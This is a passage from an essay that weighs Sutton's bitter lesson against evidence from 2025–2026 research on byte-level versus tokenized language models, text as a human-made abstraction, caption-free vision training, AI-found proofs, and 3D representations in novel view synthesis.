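On English, H-Net started behind the token model, overtook it after 30 billion bytes of training data, and then widened its lead. Sutton would predict this crossing, with tokens as the abstraction that helps early. H-Net averaged 58.2% on seven standard tests, against 55.5% for the token model. It was also much more robust to questions corrupted with odd capitals, repeated letters and missing letters, averaging 40.9% against 32.3%.

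Learning the boundaries accounts for less of this than it seems. A one-level H-Net with learned boundaries had a loss of 0.728 on English, no better than the version that used spaces. The improvement on English came from adding a second level, and on code the version that used spaces did as well as the two-level model. Learned boundaries were far better only on Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Learning seems most valuable where people don't have a good rule for placing boundaries.

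DNA is an extreme case of this, since it is one long string of four letters without spaces or punctuation. On the human genome, H-Net reached the same prediction error as models that read single letters, with about 3.6 times less data. The H-Nets had roughly twice as many parameters (64 to 66 million against 29 to 33 million), but their main network was meant to process only one position in three, so the extra parameters may not have required much more computation. Since the other models had no larger units, the result is evidence that a learned abstraction beats raw input, and it doesn't count against abstraction in general.

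Plain byte models did poorly in these experiments. In a smaller comparison at equal computation, an ordinary transformer had a loss of 0.756 with tokens and 0.859 with bytes.

### The best token length falls as computation grows

If people have to choose the average chunk length, they can measure which one is best. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 BLT models and 320 models with conventional tokens. The models had from 50 million to nearly 7 billion parameters, and their training budgets ran from $5 \times 10^{18}$ to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The researchers set BLT's threshold to give average chunks of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bytes. The conventional models used single characters, Llama 3's tokenizer, two versions of it with 75% and 90% of the vocabulary switched off, and SuperBPE, whose tokens can contain several words and average 6.16 bytes.

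They fitted two scaling laws. One gives the best amount of training text in bytes, $B^*$, for a training budget $C$ and a compression rate $T$:

$$B^* = B_0\,C^{\alpha}\,T^{\beta}$$

For the BLT models, $\alpha$ was 0.475 and $\beta$ was 0.479. The main network's computation is about $6NB/T$, where $N is its number of parameters, $B$ the bytes of text and $T$ the bytes per chunk. If a team doubles its chunks from two bytes to four, the same computation allows $N \times B$ to double. Because $\beta$ is close to one half, the best way to use this is to multiply both the parameters and the text by about 1.4.

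The ratio of bytes to parameters therefore stays near 60 for English, whatever the compression rate. A model with a billion parameters should train on about 60 billion bytes, which is 60 billion one-byte tokens or about 13 billion tokens of 4.57 bytes. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, holds only for one kind of tokenizer.

The other law gives the lowest loss that a budget can reach at each compression rate. Written in terms of the best rate $T^*$, it is

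$$L^*(C,T) = E + L_0\,C^{\gamma} + F\left[\ln\frac{T}{T^*(C)}\right]^2 \qquad T^*(C) = \frac{T_0}{C^{\delta}}$$

With $\gamma$ negative, the first two terms are an ordinary scaling law. The last term penalizes units of the wrong length. It is zero at the best rate, and it penalizes units twice the best length as much as units half the best length. If $\delta$ is above zero, the best rate falls as the budget grows. $\delta$ was 0.035 for the BLT models and 0.129 for conventional tokens, and neither 95% confidence interval included zero.

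The fitted values give these optimal rates, in bytes per token:

| Training FLOPs | Best rate, BLT fit | Best rate, token fit | Best of the five token sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.57 |
| $10^{20}$ | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.57 |
| $10^{21}$ | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.16 |
| $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.71 |

At the largest budget, the tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary switched off beat the full one by only 0.0013 bits per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are small and base their claim on $\delta$ instead. The token fit predicts a gap about seven times as large at that budget, so its estimate of 2.8 bytes is probably too low.

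The direction of the trend fits the bitter lesson well, since more computation favours a finer abstraction, but it's much less clear where the trend leads. The token fit reaches one byte per token at about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, less compute than the largest language models of 2024 used, and then goes below one byte, which is impossible. The BLT fit falls so slowly that the best chunk would still be about 2.3 bytes at $10^{26}$ FLOPs and would not shrink to a single byte until $10^{36}$ FLOPs.

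Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens help because they let the model do more computation on each sentence. The extra computation also makes the model more expensive to use, so a company with many customers may reasonably choose tokens longer than the law's optimum. An earlier scaling study, from 2024, concluded by contrast that larger models should have larger vocabularies, which usually means longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues covered a wider range of compression rates and budgets, and found that the benefit of a larger vocabulary diminishes with scale.

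Doubling the length of English text by inserting meaningless bytes raised the best rate from 3.7 bytes to 7.0, so the best rate mostly depends on how much information the text contains. It was 8.1 bytes for Hindi and 5.7 for Russian. A single tokenizer for many languages can't easily match all of these rates, because its compression of each language depends on how much of that language was in the text used to build it. BLT and H-Net can adapt more easily.

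### Equal size or equal computation

The penalty for single bytes is large in these experiments, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, argue that the extra arithmetic is partly useful. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters in which every layer works on single bytes. These had a lower loss than token models with the same number of parameters, but the token models always did better when training computation was equal. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model averaged 58.6% over 21 groups of question-answering tasks and the token model 56.8%, but the byte model had to process more than four times as many positions for the same text.

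The byte models also had two aids that the token models lacked by default. For the first 30% of training, they read bytes in averaged groups of four and predicted the next four without regard to order. Each byte's vector also included learned information about the last five to eight bytes as a group. Both aids build in the assumption that nearby bytes belong together, so these models still relied on some human knowledge about text.

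Wang and colleagues then gave the token models extra computation by running the text through the same layers four times, which adds no parameters. These looped models closed most of the gap in loss and answered more questions correctly than the byte models did. So the byte models' lead at equal size came largely from extra computation, which token models can also use.

Bytes had their clearest advantage in spelling. CUTE tests skills such as spelling a word, deleting a letter or swapping two letters. After fine-tuning that included similar tasks, a byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99.2%, while a token model with 3 billion scored 80.8%. The large token model swapped letters correctly in only 18% of real words but in 89.5% of random strings. This is probably because a familiar word is often a single token, whereas a random string breaks into short pieces that leave its letters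 visible.

Some hierarchical models share this weakness. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared models that work on bytes throughout with models that do most of their processing on whole words. The plain byte models did much better on CUTE, but neither type clearly won on general benchmarks. Models that alternated between the two levels were a compromise, and trained up to twice as fast as the plain byte models.

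### Word-like units that nobody built in

Wang and colleagues also looked for units inside a plain byte model with a billion parameters. They had it copy phrases of six five-letter words with the spaces removed, such as "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily". In the middle layers, the model repeatedly attended to a few positions near the ends of words, using the same position for several letters in a row. This suggests that the model had gathered information about each word at one position.

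In a harder test, the researchers checked whether some layers could run on only the gathered information. They divided the text into short spans, about one for every four bytes. Before a chosen group of layers, they averaged the vectors in each span, ran those layers on the averages alone, and added the resulting changes back to the individual bytes, all without retraining the model. Layers 21 to 27 of the model's 28 could run this way with almost no loss of performance, but doing the same to earlier layers seriously hurt performance. A token model got much worse at almost every group of layers they tried.

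The evidence for word-like units is good but indirect. The spans came from a separate, smaller byte model, which marked a boundary wherever it had given the next byte a low probability. The test therefore shows that the large model's late layers can work with such units, but not that the large model forms the same boundaries itself. The comparison with the token model is also slightly uneven, because the token model's spans averaged four tokens, or roughly 18 bytes, so each vector had to represent several words.

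Lee and colleagues found similar units in ordinary transformers without either of Wang and colleagues' aids. They measured how uncertain a byte model was before each byte and compared this with the token boundaries from Llama 2's tokenizer. If you pick one byte that starts a token and one that doesn't, the model is more uncertain about the byte that starts a token in about 83% of cases. BPE merges bytes that often occur together, and a network that predicts bytes well will find the same regularities. The tokenizer therefore looks like a shortcut to something the network can learn anyway, at least when it reads from left to right.

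### When the training objective scatters the bytes

Lee and colleagues tested that condition by comparing two training objectives at budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The first, used by most language models, is to predict the next unit from everything before it. The second, masked diffusion, hides randomly chosen units of a text and trains the model to restore them in any order.

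For left-to-right models, the disadvantage of using bytes shrank quickly with scale. The byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as the token models to reach a loss of 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. Lee and colleagues extrapolate that the two would reach the same loss at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. For masked diffusion models, bytes needed 34 times as much computation as tokens to reach a loss of 1.2, and the projected point of equal loss is about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, roughly 30,000 times the computation projected for left-to-right models.

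They propose that this happens because a byte means little without its neighbours. A left-to-right model always sees the whole beginning of a word when it predicts the next letter. Masking can leave a byte model with only a few scattered letters, while each unmasked token still carries a whole piece of a word. To test this, they trained left-to-right models on text in a scrambled order. Shuffling everything hurt the byte model much more than the token model. Shuffling bytes only within blocks of eight, with the blocks kept in order, did the least harm.

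So whether the tokenizer is worth keeping depends on the type of model the designers choose. A left-to-right model can soon do without it, but it may save a diffusion model computation for many years.

### When bytes would catch up

Lee and colleagues' byte model did worse than a token model of the same size trained on the same text, averaging 44.2% against 46.2%, whereas Wang and colleagues' byte models did better. The two aids probably explain much of the difference, since Lee and colleagues used a standard transformer without them. The aids may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that byte models do best with about three times as much text per parameter as token models, while Limisiewicz and colleagues found a constant ratio. Reading four bytes at a time early in training lets a model train on 1.9 times as much text with the same computation.

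At equal computation, all three groups found tokens ahead of single bytes or characters. Results from two of the groups clearly suggest that the lead is shrinking. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' experiments, single characters trailed Llama 3's tokens by 0.204 bits per byte at $10^{19}$ FLOPs and by 0.055 at $2 \times 10^{21}$. Lee and colleagues' ratio fell from 7.9 to 2.3, an early sign that the lead could reverse.

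Wang and colleagues' fitted formulas imply a crossing, although their paper doesn't predict one. The byte models have a lower fitted floor, 0.815 bits per byte against 0.859, and would overtake the ordinary token models at about $10^{21}$ FLOPs. Against token models with the same two aids, the crossing comes at about $6 \times 10^{21}$, which is surprisingly close to Lee and colleagues' $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ given the different networks and data. But fitted floors are unreliable, and neither group trained byte models that beat token models at these scales.

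Bits per byte may also be biased toward one side of the comparison. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* cites work by Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showing that the measure isn't fully independent of the tokenizer and that a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A gap of a hundredth of a bit is therefore a weak basis for choosing between tokens and bytes.

If the crossing is near $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the largest models passed it years ago, yet tokenizers are still in use. Qwen3.8 still used BPE in late 2026, though it is only one family of models, and the leading American laboratories may have made other choices. Even at the crossing, there are good reasons to keep a tokenizer, because a byte model only draws level in training and still takes more compute to run. A slightly wrong token length also does little harm. By the BLT fit, using 4.57 bytes per token where 3.3 is best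 adds only about 0.003 bits per byte at $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

Byte models may become faster to run with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few units and the large model checks them all at once. Wang and colleagues simulated this and found that the large model accepted about 9.5 bytes of text per check, whether the models used bytes or tokens. This would remove much of the extra waiting, but the large model would still have to process every byte.

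A company can also remove a model's tokenizer without training a new model from scratch. *One Byte, One Token* describes converting a finished model with 27 billion parameters to single bytes by replacing the vocabulary and its vectors, leaving the rest of the network's design alone, and continuing training with about $10^{21}$ FLOPs. The converted model kept most of its abilities and could work directly with letters, but it ran more slowly and lost some of its knowledge about characters. The paper does not claim that the converted model is stronger than the original.

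## Is human language itself a hand-designed abstraction?

Even a model that reads single bytes is reading text that people wrote. The sentence "The ball hit the front pin and eight pins fell" omits which two pins stayed up and whether the ball was spinning, whether it is split into bytes or tokens. Using text at all matters more here than how the text is split, because the person who described the throw had already left out most of the information about it.

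The medium can affect how easy a pattern is to see even when no information is lost. In the original ARC puzzles, a solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of small coloured grids. Writing a 30-by-30 grid as text, row by row, puts each cell about 30 positions away from the cell below it, while in an image the two cells touch. A vertical line is therefore obvious in the image but scattered through the text, although both contain the whole puzzle.

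### Xie's case against text

The computer vision researcher Saining Xie argues that language models break the bitter lesson. He made this case in an interview, and JEPAwiki's *Saining Xie Interview (7 hours, 2025)* gives extracts in English. Xie co-founded AMI Labs, a world-model startup, with Yann LeCun, who thinks large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

Researchers usually call language models self-supervised because they learn by predicting parts of their data, without human labels. Xie calls them "strongly supervised". People have spent thousands of years processing their experience into words, so in his view the text already contains the labels. Datawhale's course notes, *Debates One and Two*, explain the next step of his argument using his terms X space and Y space. X space is the physical world as sensors record it, including noise. Y space is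 what people add, such as labels, categories and descriptions. Sutton wanted search and learning to find the structure in the world, but a language model stays in Y space, where people have already found it. Xie concludes that "in a certain sense, LLMs are anti-Bitter Lesson".

He doesn't deny that text works, but he compares it to opium and to a crutch because adding more always makes you happier, but your legs never get stronger. Sutton describes a similar pattern of early help and later harm. Datawhale adds that the later harm might be hard to notice because a language model's rising scores may partly reflect good memory, which can also let a student do well in an exam without understanding much.

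The argument is convincing about where text comes from but less so about what follows from that. Sutton objected to built-in knowledge because it stops a method from using more computation, and language models have used a huge amount. Xie's standard would also rule out almost any input. He says that pixels are "not Bitter Lesson enough" either, because people defined the regular grid and made it for human eyes, but people design every sensor. It makes more sense to treat hand design as a matter of degree, since a caption consists almost entirely of someone's opinion about which things in a scene are important, and a camera's grid contains no such opinion.

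### Rogers's loophole

Rogers, a language researcher, makes a similar point in her ICLR Blogposts essay. She points out that Sutton warned against researchers using their own knowledge of a field but didn't mention knowledge that enters through the training data, which leaves a "giant loophole for handcrafted resources".

Rogers thinks readers take the analogy with chess and Go too far. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose where to learn, and rely on every result equally. Text has to come from somebody first, researchers have to take what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it. She doesn't think machine-written text solves this, since the model that writes it learned from people.

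Researchers now choose training data by checking which selections raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers also sees this as a return to an old habit, and compares collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern to the way early AI researchers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. A small number of patterns make up much of ordinary language, so the method covers common cases well. But it leaves a long tail of rare cases, and nobody knows which of them the model has missed.

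Xie and Rogers want opposite remedies. Xie would turn to video and other continuous signals, and reduce the language model to "a simple communication interface". Rogers thinks models can't avoid depending on people wherever they have to represent human knowledge, so she wants the field to reward the people who contribute it. She is surely right about some subjects, such as the tax code, which a model can't learn from video unless the video shows the text.

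### Sutton's view of language models

Sutton took some time to decide whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Rogers quotes, he called it "an interesting question". He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience.

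By 2026 he had settled on calling them both a positive and a negative example, as he told Sequoia Capital. They are a positive example because the internet let a general method scale enormously, and a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than everything stored on it. He was cautious about the negative half, saying only that it "seems like it could be" a case of relying too much on human knowledge.

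Sutton and Xie predict different problems. If text leaves out something a task needs, like the spin of the ball, the scaling curve has a floor. If text merely runs out, the curve would keep falling with more text, but there is no more to train on. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) raises both problems, calling text "a lossy compression of reality" and saying that high-quality text is nearly exhausted. A better learning algorithm or machine-generated examples could help with a shortage, but getting below a floor requires a different medium.

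Sutton called synthetic data "just a big mistake" because a program that generates data describes a world far smaller than the real one. Javed gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation. Someone would need to know how such a drone should work before they could generate the right data, while a drone that flew around would produce the data itself. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build each simulator and to fix it whenever it failed to match the road. He wants agents to learn from simulators too, but ones they build and can correct themselves.

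Sutton's other main complaint is that a language model's weights never change while people use it. This problem has nothing to do with language, because a video model with frozen weights would also have it, and a language model could avoid it by continuing to learn.

### Examples, rules and AlphaZero

One reply to Xie, in Datawhale, is that text supplies examples, whereas Sutton objected to hand-written rules and features, and that learning from text is the same in method as learning from a database of chess games. This reply has some merit. Even if a thousand chess books advise against putting a knight on the edge of the board, nothing in the model's code forces it to agree. Later training on games won by such knights could change its estimate, but could not change the boundaries between BPE tokens.

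AlphaZero was given rules and no examples, while its predecessor AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from playing. AlphaZero is the best illustration of the bitter lesson, so the lesson can't be that rules are the problem and examples are harmless. It matters more whether a system can keep learning without people. A program with exact rules can play any number of new games and find out who won, while a program that has only a collection of old games can only imitate them.

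Defenders of text can also point out that language came from billions of speakers who weren't designing it for machine learning. Researchers wrote chess features and phoneme models to make a particular system work, and each reflected a theory simple enough to write down. Sutton distrusts hand-made schemes because they are too simple for the world, and the text on the internet isn't simple. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't make text safe to rely on. People didn't play Go for machine learning either, and AlphaZero did better without their games. People also leave out a lot of what a machine would need, because they write for readers who already know things like roughly how heavy a bowling ball is.

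### A thinking tool or a thin channel

Manning agrees with Xie that language is an abstraction made by people, and thinks that is why it is valuable. He told Latent Space that LeCun has never appreciated the power of language. By Manning's account, LeCun thinks intelligence is basically visual and language is a "low bit rate communication mechanism" far inferior to the video that comes in through the eyes. Xie holds much the same view and says that language is not even a tool for making decisions.

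Manning argues from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, excellent vision and better short-term memory, and they can plan and make primitive tools. But humans understand and build far more, and Manning credits language, which gave them symbols to reason with. He calls language a "cognitive tool", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, which also covers mathematics and programming languages. Such tools let people follow long chains of cause and effect.

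Manning's comparison of chimpanzees and humans shows at most how much language adds to an animal that can already see, remember and plan. It doesn't show that a machine can start from language and learn the rest. Xie quotes Sutton as saying that the intelligence of a squirrel is the hard problem and that writing code would be easy afterwards. Manning and Sutton could both be right, since Manning is explaining the step from chimpanzee to human and Sutton is talking about everything before it.

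AlphaZero is awkward for both sides here. It plans many moves ahead without a word of language, so language isn't necessary for long chains of reasoning. It does work with symbols, though. People gave it a board on which every point is black, white or empty, which supports Manning's broader claim that symbolic representations are powerful. The board is also an extremely thin channel. A position on its 361 points takes at most

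$$361 \times \log_2 3 \approx 572 \text{ bits}$$

whereas one uncompressed Push-T image takes about 1.2 million. The thin channel does no harm in Go because almost nothing outside those 572 bits affects the result. A low bit rate is therefore not a fault in itself. What matters is whether the missing bits matter for the task, and for a robot that has to grip a wet glass they probably do.

LeCun's account of why text works is closer to Manning's position than one might expect. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that a system that could do it would come to understand the world. He was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text instead. He explains that a model can give each word a probability because there are only so many words, whereas nobody knows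 how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. Text is easy to predict partly because people have already divided the world into words.

LeCun also argues that science depends on finding representations that leave out whatever can't be predicted. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. He wants machines to discover abstractions like this for themselves. But people have already discovered many of them, and a model that learns them from physics textbooks has little need to rediscover them. So LeCun and Manning agree that intelligence needs abstraction, but disagree about whether a machine should learn the abstractions people have already developed.

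### Training vision with and without captions

Manning complained that in models which combine vision and language, "it's the language that's doing 90% of the work". Xie would say this happens because researchers use language as a crutch. Experiments can test whether vision needs language.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) compares two ways of training an image encoder. CLIP uses images with captions, and learns to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. DINOv2 uses images alone, and learns to give similar vectors to different views of the same picture. CLIP encoders had usually done better when connected to a language model, but they had also trained on billions of varied images from the web, while image-only methods had used far smaller or narrower collections. Fan and colleagues used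 both methods to train encoders of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion images. They then connected each encoder to a Llama 3 language model and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about images.

CLIP hardly improved beyond 3 billion parameters. The image-only encoders kept improving with size, and from 5 billion parameters they beat CLIP on average. They were strongest on questions that depend on looking closely, while CLIP did better on charts and on text in images. An image-only encoder with 7 billion parameters closed that gap after training on 8 billion examples. A second image-only method, which learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, also kept improving with size, so the trend isn't specific to DINOv2.

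Sutton's pattern predicts this crossing, and the crossing is quite good evidence for it because both methods used the same images and the same test. CLIP probably plateaus because a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, so a large encoder soon has little more to learn from it.

Language still played a part in the image-only results. The images came from a collection of captioned web pictures that other researchers had assembled for CLIP. When Fan and colleagues used ImageNet, a smaller and more conventional collection, larger image-only models did no better than small ones. Training on more images that contained writing especially helped the encoder read text and charts, so it picked up some language through pixels. The questions were also answered by a language model, Llama 3. Fan and colleagues, who include Xie and LeCun, showed that an image encoder can do without captions,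 which is a much narrower claim than that AI can do without language.

The following year, Tong and colleagues, again including Xie and LeCun, trained models from scratch on text and visual data together. Adding raw video to 520 billion tokens of text slightly improved the model's predictions of web text. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, probably because captions are unlike ordinary prose. But the captioned images were essential for answering questions about pictures and for generating them. This counts against Xie's comparison of language to opium, although he could reply that it only shows how heavily models depend on language at this scale.

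Language influenced even the video in these experiments, because by default a frozen encoder trained on captioned images, SigLIP 2, turned every frame into vectors before it reached the main model. When Tong and colleagues used raw pixels instead, the model generated worse images but was only slightly worse at answering questions, and they think raw pixels may do well with more computation. They also fitted scaling laws and found that vision needs far more data than language, while language needs larger models. This fits Xie's prediction that world models can be fairly small because they don't have to store everything. It also means that a team that gives up text needs far more data to replace it.

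*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that language weakens vision. Its models all trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of language. Every measure of visual understanding improved as the amount of language increased, with the largest relative gains on questions about knowledge, charts and text in images. The benefit extended beyond answering questions in language, since the models also got better at the purely visual task of removing noise from images, even without a caption to guide them.

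This is consistent with Xie's argument, since a crutch helps at first. Total training also grew fivefold across the comparison, and the results don't show how much 200 billion more tokens of visual data would have helped. To find out whether language is a crutch, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times as much visual data and see whether the benefit shrinks. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it might, at least for captions.

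### What the proofs of 2026 show

Training on human text does not limit a language model to what people already know. In 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so they could not have copied the proofs from the internet. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

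But Sutton's prediction was about a shortage of data, and mathematics is one of the few fields where a system can make its own. As LeCun and Manyika describe it, the model produces many candidate answers, something rates them, and training makes answers like the good ones more likely. Usually people have to rate the answers or help train a network that does. When the answers are programs or proofs, a computer can check them, so the system can rate itself. A system can also search while in use, by generating many lines of reasoning and pursuing those that a second network scores highly. LeCun says systems that do this are "no longer pure LLMs".

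These are search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommends. Like Go, formal mathematics has exact rules and a checker whose verdict is final, and the system learns something from every attempt without human help. Rogers's contrast between games and text doesn't apply to formal mathematics, and she herself makes an exception for "abstract logic".

It is harder to tell how much search and reinforcement learning contributed. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Reciting something it had read would not have taken that long, so computation at the time of use clearly mattered.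 A certificate from the proof checker Lean confirms that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the underlying model's skill came from practice with checkable answers and how much from reading mathematics that people had written.

Both probably mattered, in which case these systems are more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero, because they began with human examples and then improved by other means. That counts against the view that text sets a ceiling, but it fits Sutton's position fairly well. He had asked whether systems that get their data from experience would overtake language models. In mathematics, language models may have avoided being overtaken by learning from experience themselves.

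The success may not carry over to fields where no program can check the answers, such as whether a legal strategy is wise or whether a drone has learned to navigate by echo. LeCun points out that paying experts to write or rate answers becomes extremely expensive as the range of questions grows, and that there are always unusual questions nobody prepared for. A drone's crashes at least provide feedback, but feedback on legal advice might take years, so a shortage of human data would hurt most in fields like law.

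The clearest test would be a system that reaches the same level with no human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and is a former student of Sutton's, has founded a laboratory called Ineffable Intelligence. According to Huxiu's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), an interview with the AI researcher Tian Yuandong, the laboratory hopes to rely purely on reinforcement learning, without large language models. Tian, who co-founded a different AI startup, thinks the lack of a pretrained foundation will limit this approach. His doubt is reasonable because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. When two Go programs play at random, one of them still wins, so they can learn from the start. A program that writes mathematical symbols at random will almost never prove anything interesting, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

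## Objects and three-dimensional structure

Sutton lists objects and space among the things not to build in. They are harder cases for his argument than language, because people invented words, while a bowling ball is a separate object in three-dimensional space whether or not anyone describes it. A system that starts with objects and space therefore starts with something true about the world. If any built-in knowledge stays useful in vision once data and computation are plentiful, it should be knowledge of objects and space.

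### Sitzmann's forecast for computer vision

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, wrote in early 2026 that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away", as Woods reports in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (2026). Researchers currently train separate models to track points, divide images into objects and reconstruct scenes in 3D. Sitzmann expects a single model that goes from perception to action to absorb all of these. Reconstructing a kitchen is useful to a robot only as a step towards a task such as picking up a mug, and a network trained on the whole task can form whatever intermediate description it needs. On this view, explicit 3D models and even camera poses (the camera's position and direction for each image) are hand-crafted, as edge detectors were, and learned representations will replace them too.

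His evidence comes from novel view synthesis, in which a system takes a few photographs of a scene and draws it from a new position. The established methods build an explicit 3D model. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and uses a fixed formula to project them onto the new image. Newer methods leave out the 3D model and train a transformer to turn the photographs directly into the new view.

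Another group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the clearest scaling test of the two approaches in *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*. They retrained existing systems on between 1,202 and 66,033 filmed scenes, mostly of houses, and added two systems of their own, PT-LVSM and UP-LVSM. The table gives the accuracy of the new views in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of three decibels roughly halves the squared error.

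| System | Explicit 3D model | Camera poses used in training | 1,202 scenes | 4,121 | 16,449 | 66,033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | Yes | All images | 25.2 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| NoPoSplat | Yes | New views only | 25.1 | 25.3 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| LVSM | No | All images | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| PT-LVSM | No | New views only | 20.8 | 22.9 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| UP-LVSM | No | None | 21.0 | 24.0 | 26.9 | 28.8 |

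The two systems with explicit 3D models gained little from 55 times more data. UP-LVSM started 4.6 decibels behind LVSM and finished 1.2 ahead, the reversal the bitter lesson predicts. PT-LVSM's win over NoPoSplat is less clear, because NoPoSplat stayed ahead on a second measure, which compares local structure in the images.

It's also doubtful that camera poses are a handicap in general. Wang and colleagues blame errors in the poses, which software estimates by matching points between photographs. They repeated the test on Objaverse, a collection of digital 3D models, where a computer draws the images and can record the camera's exact position. With 128,000 objects, LVSM reached 30.2 decibels with poses, while UP-LVSM reached only 26.1 without them and had almost stopped improving. So the poses may have held systems back on filmed scenes because of these errors rather than because people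 supplied them.

UP-LVSM, which does without pose data, also keeps some geometry. It compresses each camera's viewpoint into seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation. A formula then turns these into a ray of light for every pixel. When Wang and colleagues replaced this part with a more general pose estimator, accuracy fell from 28.8 to 20.9 decibels.

Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025) removed the form as well. In XFactor, which they describe in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, one network takes two frames of a video and describes the camera's movement between them in 256 numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network uses the first frame and those numbers to draw the second frame. The numbers could simply encode the second frame's contents, so the researchers usually give the networks different parts of the frames. If the first network gets the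 left half of both frames, the second has to draw the right half, so it is helped by the camera's movement and very little by the contents of the left half.

The test of XFactor was to apply the numbers from one video to a different scene. If the numbers describe a camera movement, the view of the new scene should move in the same way. XFactor did far better than two earlier systems that learned poses without labels, which had mostly learned to blend the photographs they were given.

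Mitchel and colleagues then made a simplified version of the network use standard camera poses. Its score on a 100-point measure of how well the movement transferred fell from 39.4 to 26.4 on one set of videos, but only from 36.8 to 35.7 on another. XFactor's pictures still blur and warp when the new viewpoint is far from the old one. The researchers point out that pictures from similar systems trained with true poses do too.

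Sitzmann's group has also fitted scaling laws, but the results match his forecast less closely. *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with no explicit 3D model that beat the best earlier method that used one, by 30.0 decibels to 28.1. It matched LVSM with about a third of the training computation, because it processes the photographs once and reuses the output for every new view. This held for two input photographs, but with four its scaling curve flattened early.

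Kim and colleagues fixed this by building geometry into the way the network compares image patches. The comparison now uses the cameras' relative positions, so it respects a symmetry of space in which moving the scene and its cameras together changes nothing. The curve then kept falling. LVSM kept improving for longer without the change, but it processes every photograph again for each new view. The geometry may therefore compensate for a design that uses less computation, rather than supply something a network could never learn. Compressing the scene into a learned description of fixed size made scaling much worse, so an abstraction can be a bottleneck even when nobody designed its contents.

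Together, the experiments are strong evidence against using an explicit 3D model as a view synthesiser's internal representation, but much weaker evidence against using camera geometry. They also concern a task where the goal is to produce an image, whereas Sitzmann's forecast is about robots.

He acknowledged to Woods that video models suffer from a "goldfish problem". In a version of Minecraft generated by a video model, a player can look at a mountain, turn away, and turn back to find that it has vanished or changed shape. He also said that "pixels don't control a robot". His group has tried giving a video model a picture of a desk and asking it to generate a video of someone picking up a mug, which serves as a plan for the robot. They then track the hand in the video and have the robot copy its path. A tracked hand is the kind of intermediate representation he expects to disappear, although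 he calls the project only a first step.

### Sridhar's reply: 3D as a measurement

Srinath Sridhar, who works on computer vision at Brown University, replied to Sitzmann in *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (February 2026). He accepts the bitter lesson but denies that it applies to 3D. He distinguishes a physical quantity from the digital format that records it. People devised point clouds, meshes and radiance fields, but not the shape of a mug, which anyone can measure. Unlike the mug's shape, a grammar that a linguist writes for a language is a theory.

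Sridhar's best example is the medical CT scan. A computer reconstructs the three-dimensional scan from many X-ray images, yet researchers treat the result as raw data. Ordinary photographs are also reconstructions, since a camera's sensor records only one colour at each point and software fills in the other two. Sridhar asks why a 3D reconstruction from photographs shouldn't count as raw data if a photograph does. Once the measurements exist, he is happy to leave the rest to general methods and computation.

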